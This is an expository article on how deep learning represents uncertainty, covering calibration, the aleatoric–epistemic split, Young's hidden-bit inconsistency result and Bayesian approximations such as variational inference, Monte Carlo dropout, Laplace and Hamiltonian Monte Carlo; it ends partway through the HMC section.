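# How deep learning represents uncertainty about the model itself: Bayesian approximations, ensembles and credal sets

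## What a network's probability says and what it leaves out

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or chest X-rays, into a fixed list of classes. It also outputs a probability for each class, and users tend to read the largest as a measure of how confident they can be in its choice. A doctor might act on a diagnosis with a probability of 0.97 but order a second test at 0.55.

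Those probabilities are estimates. The network computes them from its weights, which are internal constants fitted to a limited set of training examples. Different weights that fitted the examples equally well might have given a different answer. Researchers in uncertainty quantification distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if someone knew the true probabilities, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model. They dispute how clean that division is. An ordinary classifier gives one number per class, and a reader can't tell from it how much of each kind of uncertainty is involved.

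### From an input to a list of probabilities

For a task with $K$ classes, the last layer of the network produces $K$ real numbers, the logits, one for each class. Logits can be negative and can add up to anything. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which form the network's predictive distribution for that input. It guarantees only that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. A network trained to separate cats from dogs will therefore divide all the probability between cat and dog even when the input is a photograph of a bus, because it has no other class.

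Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, usually the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. With logarithms to base 2, so that the unit is the bit, a network that gave the correct class 0.9 pays 0.15 bits, one that gave it 0.5 pays 1 bit, and one that gave it 0.01 pays 6.6 bits. (Most software uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.)

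This penalty is a good choice because it favors accurate probabilities. Suppose that inputs of a certain kind belong to class 1 seven times in ten. If a network gives class 1 the probability $p$ on all of them, its average penalty is $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at exactly $p = 0.7$. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) repeats the general result that the expected log loss is smallest only when the predictive distribution equals the true conditional distribution. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule.

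The guarantee concerns the expected loss, which nobody can compute. Real training sets are finite, and most have only one label for each input. Once a large network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, the easiest way left to lower the training loss is to push the probabilities closer to 0 and 1, whether or not that confidence is justified. Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Over one stretch of training, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network overfit its log loss, so its probabilities got worse even as it classified more images correctly.

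### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies: out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Writing $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $\hat{P}$ for the probability attached to it and $Y$ for the true class, the condition is

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. The choice of bins affects the result, so small differences in ECE are unreliable.

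Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, with confidence well above accuracy. They reduced the ECE to 1.3% with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number $T$ fitted on held-out data. With $T = 2$, for example, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.51 instead of 0.67. The ranking of the classes does not change, so accuracy stays the same.

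The common claim that neural networks are overconfident is no longer a safe generalisation. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that several newer image networks are underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand classes, but the probabilities it gave its predictions were too low, and its ECE was 0.094. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016.

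All of these figures describe test data that resemble the training data. Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use, is common. It can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner, a pathology laboratory changes its staining protocol, or a model built on patients in one country is used in another. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied eight tasks with such shifts and found that methods which improve calibration on shifted data often worsen it on unshifted data. The extreme case of shift is an out-of-distribution input, which comes from a different source altogether, like the bus above.

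Recalibration can make calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues corrupted ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity, and at the two worst levels every recalibration method they tried left one network, EVA, with a higher ECE than no recalibration. Temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at level 4 and 0.034 at level 5. Calibration depends on the population of inputs as well as the network. A temperature fitted to one population corrects the errors that the network makes on that population, which may differ from its errors on another.

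### Two ways to arrive at one half

Even if the data never shift and a network is perfectly calibrated, its probabilities can be wrong for individual cases, because calibration is a property of groups of predictions and a group can mix very different cases. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Experts Don't Cheat* with a predictor of coin flips. It might output 0.5 for heads because the coin is fair, or because it cannot distinguish two equally common coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. In the second case, half of the results over many flips are still heads, so 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, although it is wrong by 0.4 for each coin.

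Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, put the same point in terms of averaging. Let $\alpha$ be a coin's chance of landing heads. One person has no idea about the coin and spreads belief evenly over all values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Another is certain that $\alpha = 1/2$. To predict the next flip, each averages $\alpha$ over their beliefs, and each gets one half:

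$$\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad 1 \cdot \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Averaging removes the only thing that distinguished the two people. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wrote that not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal are "two quite different states of knowledge".

The difference matters when a decision-maker doesn't have to choose immediately. Many Bayesians argue that it doesn't matter, and they are right that someone forced to bet on the next flip now should bet the same way in both cases. But as Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe, a decision-maker can often refuse or delay a decision, or first take steps to reduce the uncertainty. For example, fifty tosses before betting would help someone estimate the unknown coin's bias, but would add nothing useful if the coin were already known to be fair.

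Two outcomes from the same coin or image can reveal the difference. If you pick one of the two biased coins at random and the first toss lands heads, the coin is nine times as likely to be the heads-biased one as the tails-biased one, and the chance of heads on the second toss is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. With a fair coin it stays at 0.5. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with two sets of images. One contains Rubin figures, which can be seen as either a vase or two faces. The other mixes clear vases and clear faces that the classifier has had too little data to tell apart. The average prediction is one half for both sets, but two people labelling the same Rubin figure will often disagree, while two people labelling the same clear vase will not.

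An ordinary training set has one label per input, which amounts to one toss per coin. Johnson and colleagues note that with such data it is in general impossible to tell how close a model is to the true probabilities without making assumptions about them. The problem has so many proposed solutions because each has to bring in an assumption. Better calibration does not supply one. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) states that ordinary calibration is a guarantee about total uncertainty and does not account for its source.

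### Entropy and the simplex

The standard way to express total uncertainty as a single number is Shannon entropy. For a distribution $p$ over $K$ classes,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k,$$

where a class with probability zero contributes nothing. With base-2 logarithms, a certain outcome has entropy 0, a 90/10 split has 0.47 bits, and a fair coin has 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. Entropy is also the average log loss that a perfect model would still pay. A high loss on some kind of input may therefore mean that the model is poor there, or that the model is perfect and the outcome is simply hard to predict, and the loss alone does not settle which. Entropy inherits this ambiguity. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that the entropy of a model's prediction is high both for inherently ambiguous inputs and for inputs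 the model has not learned. They add a practical cost: someone who uses entropy to choose which examples to pay human labellers for will spend part of the budget on hopelessly noisy ones.

The probability simplex is the set of all probability distributions over the classes. With two classes, it is the line segment from 0 to 1, because one number fixes the distribution. With three, it is a triangle whose corners represent certainty in one class and whose centre gives each class a probability of one third. A network's output is a single point on the simplex, and its entropy depends only on where that point lies, from zero at the corners to a maximum at the centre. A single point cannot show how tightly the training data constrain its position.

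### Five networks and three inputs

For example, five networks each output the probability of class 1 for three inputs in a two-class task.

| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 |

The average prediction is the same for A and B, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the average alone cannot distinguish the two inputs. On A, all five networks give even odds, as they would for a Rubin figure, but on B their predictions conflict. At most two of the five predictions for B can be correct, because the true probability cannot be 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 at once.

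Input C shows lopsided disagreement, which is common in practice. One network's prediction differs from those of the other four and moves the average closer to certainty, so C oddly has a slightly lower entropy (0.98 bits) than A, where all the networks agree. It isn't obvious how much weight a single differing prediction should get, and the scores that reduce such a row to one number treat it differently.

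Agreement among the five networks doesn't prove that they are right. They might all output 0.5 on A because they share a limitation. Johnson and colleagues show a case where an ensemble trained on plenty of data becomes confident in a wrong answer because none of its members can represent the true pattern. The spread within a row measures how much the five networks differ, and inferring how far they are from the truth requires a further argument.

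### Putting a score to work

Researchers often compare uncertainty scores using selective prediction, in which a model abstains on the inputs it is least sure of and is evaluated on the rest. If the uncertainty score is good, accuracy on the remaining inputs rises as the model abstains more often. Evaluators usually vary the share of rejected inputs from none to nearly all, plot the accuracy, and report the area under the curve.

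The second is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well a score separates two groups, such as unfamiliar and familiar inputs. It is the chance that the score ranks a random member of the first group above a random member of the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If three unfamiliar images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two familiar ones score 0.5 and 0.3, the unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Only the ranking matters, so a badly calibrated score can have a perfect AUROC. Ties count as half a win, so the entropy of the average, which is the same for inputs like A and inputs like B, would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 at separating them.

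Whether this matters depends on the task. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many methods on ImageNet with one standard architecture. An ordinary single network was highly competitive in selective prediction, where a model can decline to answer. Several other methods, including a group of separately trained networks, clearly beat it at spotting images from quite different sources. A plausible explanation is that a model can avoid many mistakes on familiar images by skipping any with a middling probability, whatever the cause. Recognising unfamiliar images may require information that a single prediction lacks.

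### Uncertainty about a distribution

A second-order representation expresses uncertainty about a predictive distribution, whereas an ordinary network gives only the distribution itself. Three kinds are most common in the literature. A posterior is the probability distribution over the network's weights given the training data, obtained by Bayes' rule. Each plausible setting of the weights gives a point on the simplex, weighted by the probability of that setting. A deep ensemble is a handful of networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starts. Their outputs are a few separate points on the simplex, like those in each row of the table. A credal set is a closed, convex region of the simplex in which all distributions are considered plausible and none is ranked above another. For input B, it might contain every probability of class 1 from 0.1 to 0.9.

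## Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Posteriors, ensembles and credal sets are all ways of trying to represent epistemic uncertainty, but researchers do not fully agree on what that is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman define aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, dice) as variability in an outcome due to inherently random effects, and epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge) as a lack of knowledge about the best model. They point out that you can be equally unsure whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Your uncertainty about the word is epistemic, because you can look it up and learn that it means "head", while your uncertainty about the next toss is aleatoric.

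*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) applies the distinction to deep networks for images. It defines aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the observations, such as sensor noise or motion blur. This uncertainty can vary with the input. For example, a network that estimates distances from a photograph should be much less sure about a featureless wall than about a textured scene. The paper defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model, "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data".

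These definitions describe epistemic uncertainty both by its source, ignorance about the model, and by what would remove it, more data. Most of the literature treats the two descriptions as equivalent.

### Splitting the total in two

The standard decomposition starts from the entropy of the averaged prediction. Let $w$ stand for the network's weights and let $\mathbb{E}_w$ mean an average over the posterior, or over the members of an ensemble. Then

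$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_w\, p(y \mid x, w)\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\, H\big(p(y \mid x, w)\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The reasoning is that fixing the weights removes all doubt about the model, so any entropy left in a single member's prediction must be aleatoric. Averaging that entropy over the members gives the aleatoric term. The rest of the total entropy is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, which measures how much an observer would learn about the weights, on average, from seeing the true outcome.

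In the earlier table of five networks and three inputs, inputs A and B both have a total uncertainty of 1 bit. The networks agree on A, so their average entropy is also 1 bit and the epistemic term is zero. They disagree on B, where their average entropy is only 0.58 bits, which leaves 0.42 bits of epistemic uncertainty. On input C, where one network differs from the others, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.09 bits.

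For numerical predictions Kendall and Gal do the same thing with variance. Their network outputs a predicted value $\hat{y}$ and a noise variance $\hat{\sigma}^2$ for each pixel, and they run it $T$ times with different sampled weights:

$$\text{Var}(y) \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat{y}_t^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat{y}_t\Big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat{\sigma}_t^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

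If three runs predict that an object is 4, 5 and 6 metres away, each with a noise variance of 0.5, the epistemic part is 0.67 and the total is 1.17. The model can learn the noise variance without labels for it, because the training loss divides each error by the predicted variance and adds the logarithm of that variance. A high predicted variance therefore reduces the penalty for a large error but adds a penalty of its own.

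Both versions use the members' own noise estimates in place of the true noise. If all five networks output 0.5 on input A because they share a limitation, the formula still counts the full bit of uncertainty as aleatoric.

Kendall and Gal also checked whether the two parts respond to data as the definitions predict. They trained a depth network on a quarter, a half and all of Make3D, a set of photographs with laser-scanned distances. In the first version of their paper, the average epistemic variance on Make3D test images fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed close to 0.5. Results on unfamiliar images fit the definitions less well. The depth network's epistemic variance on indoor photographs fell from 15.0 to 4.87, but a network that labels road scenes had an epistemic score on indoor photographs of 10.9 after training on a quarter of its data and 11.8 after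 training on all of it. The road network's aleatoric score was also more than twice as high on indoor photographs as on road scenes, although Kendall and Gal say that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar inputs. In the caption to these results, they make an exception to their definition, writing that enough training data explain away epistemic uncertainty, but not for out-of-distribution data.

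### The best model in a class, and the class itself

Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about the right model. A learning algorithm searches a fixed class of models, such as all straight-line boundaries between two categories or all weight settings of one network architecture. Approximation uncertainty is uncertainty about which model in that class is best. Model uncertainty, in their sense, is uncertainty about whether the class contains a model that matches the truth.

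Suppose the true probability of class 1 for some input is 0.9, the best model in the hypothesis class gives 0.7, and the trained model gives 0.6. The gap between 0.6 and 0.7 is an approximation error, which shrinks as the training set grows. The gap between 0.7 and 0.9 remains even with unlimited data, because no model in the hypothesis class does better overall.

Nearly all practical methods deal only with approximation uncertainty. In work on neural networks, epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about the weights of a given architecture, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that model uncertainty is "simply ignored". To include it, a modeller would have to express uncertainty over a collection of candidate model classes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider this infeasible in practice, and someone would still have to choose the collection.

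The omission can make a model look surer than it should. In one of their examples, the learner must find a rectangle that contains all the positive training points and none of the negative ones. If it considers only upright rectangles, every rectangle that fits the data contains a particular new point, so the learner is certain that the point is positive. If it also considers tilted rectangles, some that fit the same data leave the point out, so the learner is no longer certain. All else being equal, a learner with stronger assumptions reports less epistemic uncertainty, whether or not the assumptions are true.

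Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that model uncertainty nearly vanishes in deep learning, because large networks can represent almost any function and the best model in such a class is therefore very close to the truth. That leaves approximation uncertainty, which tends to be high for flexible models with sparse data. I think this is right as far as it goes, but an architecture's ability to represent a function is little evidence that training will find it. The fixed assumptions also include more than the architecture. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention the assumptions that nobody swaps a coin between tosses and that nobody adds a new outcome to the list.

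Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, proposes a third category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the variables, categories and model class are adequate. The review is weak evidence because, by its author's account, a language model generated the prose, but it explains well that possibilities the modeller left out do not widen the error bars because they do not enter the calculation. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, keep the usual two categories but concede that some choices in data collection and some ways of filling in missing values don't always fit either.

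### Coins and houses

A coin of unknown bias suits the distinction best. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the total uncertainty about the next toss is 1 bit. Averaging the entropy of the toss over all possible biases gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, and the remaining 0.28 bits are epistemic. After 50 tosses with 25 heads, the epistemic part falls to about 0.01 bits and the aleatoric part rises to almost 1 bit. The two definitions agree here because more tosses remove exactly the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the bias.

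If the coin's bias is known to be exactly one half, the textbook account treats all the uncertainty about the next toss as aleatoric. But a tossed coin obeys mechanics, and Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, observe that someone who knew its full physical state could predict the result better than chance. For that person, some of the uncertainty was epistemic, so how the uncertainty about a toss is classified depends on which measurements are available.

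This problem is common in machine learning, because the modeller decides which features describe each input. Heiss and colleagues describe a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Houses with the same price and floor area have different outcomes, so the aleatoric uncertainty is high. If half of the houses at some price and size sell, the aleatoric uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 1 bit. If adding the location splits them into two equal groups, of which 90% and 10% sell, it drops to 0.47 bits. More than half of the apparent noise in the labels therefore came from the choice of features. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that extra features also make the model harder to fit, so epistemic uncertainty goes up as aleatoric uncertainty goes down.

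They conclude that both kinds depend on the setting, meaning the features, the possible outcomes, the model class and the process that generates the data. They cite the engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, who argued in 2009 that the two terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". Kendall and Gal's conference poster hints at the same idea by describing both kinds as reducible. More training data can explain away epistemic uncertainty, and aleatoric uncertainty can be "explained away with increased sensor precision".

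Nguyen-Hien and colleagues go further and define epistemic uncertainty as any uncertainty that an experiment could reduce, so what counts as epistemic depends on which experiments are available. Their definition exposes an inconsistency in earlier work on language models. When a user asks an ambiguous question, a model's possible answers vary widely, and Hou and colleagues had measured how much that variation shrinks once someone clarifies the question. They called the reducible amount aleatoric because it originates in the data, but also proposed reducing it by asking the user what they meant. This conflicts with the usual definition of aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible.

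A modeller can avoid these problems by fixing the setting and stating it, then using "epistemic" and "aleatoric" without ambiguity. The harder objection is that the definitions can conflict even after the setting is fixed.

### A hidden bit

Young's June 2026 preprint, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The input $X$ is either 0 or 1. A single fair coin toss sets a hidden bit $J$ at the start. At $X = 0$, labels are fair coin flips independent of $J$. At $X = 1$, the label always equals $J$. All the training data come from $X = 0$, and the task is to predict the label at $X = 1$.

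Suppose researchers have tested a drug only in adults, who recover half of the time whatever the value of $J$. In children, the drug works either always or never, depending on $J$.

Before any data arrive, the label at $X = 1$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who knew $J$ would know the label, so the aleatoric term is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit. By the standard measure, all the uncertainty is epistemic. Labels from $X = 0$ are independent of $J$, so the epistemic uncertainty stays at exactly 1 bit however many of them are collected, but a single label from $X = 1$ equals $J$ and reduces it to zero.

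The model class contains the true model, so this is not the kind of uncertainty that Hüllermeier and Waegeman say methods ignore. Their statement that a good learner finds the best model in the limit assumes that the data are enough to distinguish the candidates. Here, two candidates fit every possible training set equally well but give opposite answers at $X = 1$. Ordinary validation doesn't help, because a validation set that resembles the training set contains only $X = 0$, where a prediction of one half is perfectly calibrated.

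From this Young derives an inconsistency theorem. No way of classifying predictive uncertainty satisfies both of these conditions:

- Epistemic uncertainty equals the mutual information term.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data.

The proof starts from the mutual information condition, under which the whole bit is epistemic and none of it is aleatoric. Under the vanishing condition, the bit is not epistemic, because it never vanishes. If there are only two kinds of uncertainty, it must then be aleatoric, which contradicts the first result.

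Young relaxes two extreme assumptions in the example, that labels are noiseless and that one region has no data. If the label at $X = 1$ matches $J$ only 90% of the time, 0.47 bits become aleatoric and 0.53 remain epistemic, and more data from $X = 0$ still change neither amount. Ten labels from $X = 1$ bring the epistemic part below 0.01 bits. If a small share of the training data comes from $X = 1$, the epistemic part eventually goes to zero, but slowly. With a share of 1 in 10,000 and the same label noise, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the epistemic part remains after 7,800 training examples. A training set of that size contains on average fewer than one example from $X = 1$, so in practice a region with almost no data behaves much like an empty one.

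### Three kinds instead of two

Young's remedy is to make reducibility a property of an uncertainty together with a way of collecting data. Let $EU_n$ be the mutual information after $n$ training examples. Let $EU_{\text{same}}$ be the lowest value that someone could approach by drawing any number of further examples from the same source, and $EU_{\text{wider}}$ the lowest value approachable with some wider set of options, such as sampling elsewhere. Epistemic uncertainty then has two parts:

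$$\text{sample-reducible} = EU_n - EU_{\text{same}}, \qquad \text{mechanism-reducible} = EU_{\text{same}} - EU_{\text{wider}}.$$

With aleatoric uncertainty, that makes three kinds. Here they are, in bits, for the examples so far, before any data have come in:

| Prediction | Aleatoric | Sample-reducible | Mechanism-reducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss of a coin known to be fair | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss of a coin of unknown bias | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 |
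| Hidden bit, noiseless labels | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden bit, 10% label noise | 0.47 | 0 | 0.53 |

The split adds up to the total only if the wider options can remove all the uncertainty that the original source cannot. If no feasible experiment could reach $X = 1$, $EU_{\text{wider}}$ would still be positive, and the scheme has no name for that remainder. The split also still depends on the setting, since someone who can film the coin in flight would put some of the first row's bit in a different column.

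Young has a further result that is awkward for any definition based on reduction, which is that an observation can increase epistemic uncertainty. For an observation $Z$ and a label $Y$ to be predicted, the average reduction is

$$I(J; Z) - I(J; Z \mid Y),$$

the information that $Z$ carries about the hidden variable, minus the information it would carry for someone who already knew the label. (Both terms are conditional on the existing data.) Suppose $J$ and $Y$ are two separate fair coin tosses, and $Z$ reports only whether they match. On its own $Z$ is uninformative about $J$, but together with $Y$ it determines $J$ completely, so the reduction is $0 - 1 = -1$ bit. Before the report, knowing $J$ was no help in predicting $Y$, and the 1 bit of uncertainty about $Y$ was entirely aleatoric. After it, anyone who knew $J$ could work out $Y$, so the same bit is entirely epistemic. The total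 never moved. In a simulated regression task where the hidden variable matters only outside the range of the training data, Young found the same effect on a tiny scale: the epistemic term rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats (units of natural logarithms) as the training set grew from 2 points to 32.

### What "reducible" was supposed to mean

Young anticipates the reply that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data or other, which would include a label from $X = 1$. Young answers that this reply abandons the definition as people usually write it. It makes reducibility relative to a way of collecting data, which is the point of the three-part split. And if any observation may count, including a direct observation of $J$, the definition becomes the mutual information measure and adds nothing to it.

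The reply is fair to Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who wrote that additional information can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty. Their example of such information was the meaning of a Swahili word, not more training examples. They also asked what "reducible" means before Young did. Young acknowledges this and claims only the formal proof as new. Young also credits several earlier critics, including Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, who worked through paradoxes of reducibility informally in a 2025 blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR.

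Young's better argument is about practice. Researchers often validate an uncertainty estimate by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows, and at least one widely used method has the shrinkage built into its formula. An estimate that passes such a test on the hidden-bit problem is wrong, because the correct value stays at 1 bit. (Ensembles can fail in just this way: Young proves that their disagreement can go to zero while the epistemic term stays positive.)

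Young's complaint about active learning, where a system chooses which examples people should label next, seems weaker to me. Young objects to systems that respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the original source, which would waste the whole budget in the hidden-bit example. But many active learning systems ask for a label on the uncertain input itself, and if that input is at $X = 1$, one label is enough. The waste occurs when the pool of candidates has no such inputs, as when a hospital that is unsure about a drug's effect in children can enrol only more adults.

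## Bayesian approximations

The mutual information formula averages over the posterior, so computing the epistemic term requires that distribution over weights. No exact method exists for finding it in a network of useful size. David MacKay and Radford Neal worked out the Bayesian treatment of neural networks in the 1990s, and most of the research since then has looked for approximations that are practical to compute.

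### Weighing every possible network

A Bayesian modeller starts with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights that expresses what is plausible before any data arrive. It is usually a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to all the labels in the training set $\mathcal{D}$ together. Bayes' rule combines the two:

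$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{\int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w')\, p(w')\, dw'}.$$

To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, the modeller averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighting each by its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

Suppose the weights had only three possible settings, all equally plausible beforehand, with likelihoods of 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Their posterior probabilities would be 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the first setting gave class 1 a probability of 0.9 on a new input and the second gave it 0.3, the prediction would be 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7.

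Real weights vary continuously, and both integrals run over all of them at once. The integrals have no closed formula because the network's layers make the likelihood a complicated function of the weights. Summing over a grid of weight values is also infeasible, since trying ten values for each weight takes $10^{100}$ evaluations in a network with a hundred weights, and image classifiers have millions.

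The denominator is the same for every $w$, so it cancels when a method only compares settings of the weights. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights can therefore ignore it. Such training searches for the single setting with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, and discards all other settings.

### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$. The modeller picks a family of candidates, and an optimiser looks for the one closest to the posterior. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log q(w) - \log p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$ over weights drawn from $q$, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Because the unknown denominator adds the same constant for every $q$, the optimiser can drop it and minimise

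$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The expectation is the usual log loss averaged over sampled weights, and the KL term penalizes $q$ for moving away from the prior. With little data, the penalty dominates and $q$ stays wide.

The standard choice for $q$ is the mean-field Gaussian, which gives each weight its own mean and variance and treats the weights as independent. That doubles the number of parameters to train and, as Gillis and Trappenberg note, slows training and prediction.

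The independence assumption can remove the information needed to measure epistemic uncertainty. For example, if a model with output $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ is trained on data where the two features are always equal, the data fix the sum of the weights fairly well but leave their difference uncertain. If each weight has a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9, the output variance is 0.2 on a familiar input, (1, 1), and 3.8 on (1, −1), where the features differ for the first time. The best mean-field Gaussian gives each weight a variance of 0.19, so the output variance is 0.38 on both inputs and no longer distinguishes the unfamiliar one.

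### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step to reduce overfitting. Dropout normally stops when training ends, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving it on in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. The user runs the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time, and treats the outputs as members of a Bayesian average.

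They justify this by arguing that dropout training with a penalty on large weights already performs a kind of variational inference. In the corresponding approximate distribution $q$, each column of a weight matrix is either a fitted vector or all zeros. This $q$ approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability distribution over functions.

Anyone with a dropout network can use the method without retraining the network. Gal and Ghahramani found that ten passes gave a reasonable estimate on one small regression problem, and the passes can run in parallel. They also rotated an image of a handwritten 1 in steps and ran each version through a network 100 times. The network classified two of the rotated images as 5, but the probabilities for the leading classes varied between passes over nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. Dropout also had a better test log-likelihood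 than an earlier variational method on each of ten small regression data sets.

A weakness of the method is that the modeller fixes the shape of $q$ in advance. In a model with one weight and a dropout rate of one half, the sampled weight is either 0 or the fitted value $M$. Its mean and standard deviation are both $M/2$, whether the training set has ten examples or ten million. If a hundred units contribute equally to the output, the output's standard deviation falls to a tenth of its mean, but this is due to the network's width and not the amount of data.

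Larger networks can partly compensate. Gal and Ghahramani trained versions with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and got almost the same uncertainty. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) proves that a dropout network with two or more hidden layers can match essentially any target mean and variance over a bounded region. Suitable weights therefore exist, but training may not find them, because the training objective contains no such target.

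### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. It treats the MAP solution $w^*$ as the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian to the curvature there:

$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}\big(w^*, H^{-1}\big), \qquad H = -\nabla^2 \log p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\,\Big|_{w = w^*}.$$

The standard deviation is 0.1 along a direction where the curvature is 100, because small changes to the weights quickly worsen the fit, and 1 where the curvature is 1.

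The method requires no retraining, but the matrix $H$ has one entry for each pair of weights, or $10^{12}$ for a million weights. Practitioners therefore simplify the matrix or apply the method only to the last layer, and Gillis and Trappenberg consider the last-layer versions the most practical. These versions hold all the earlier layers fixed, so if those layers map a strange input to the same internal features as a familiar one, both inputs get the same uncertainty estimate. Even the full version describes only the region around one peak and assumes a Gaussian shape there.

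### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Sampling methods draw weight settings from the posterior itself, instead of fitting a simple distribution to it, and average the resulting predictions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws the weights by simulating a moving particle whose position is the current weight setting and whose height is the negative logarithm of $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)$.

1. The algorithm gives the particle a random velocity.
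2. It simulates the particle's motion in many small steps, each of which needs the gradient of the loss on the whole training set.
3. It compares the particle's total energy before and after. In an exact simulation the two would be equal. If the energy has risen, the algorithm may reject the new position and stay at the old one, with a probability that grows with the size of the error.

The positions at the end of these rounds are the samples. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains that algorithms of this family need only a function proportional to the posterior, so they don't have to compute the denominator. The gradient also helps the particle avoid wandering at random. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Partial Differential Equation Parameter Discovery* (2021) notes that HMC can accept more of its proposals than other samplers of its kind.

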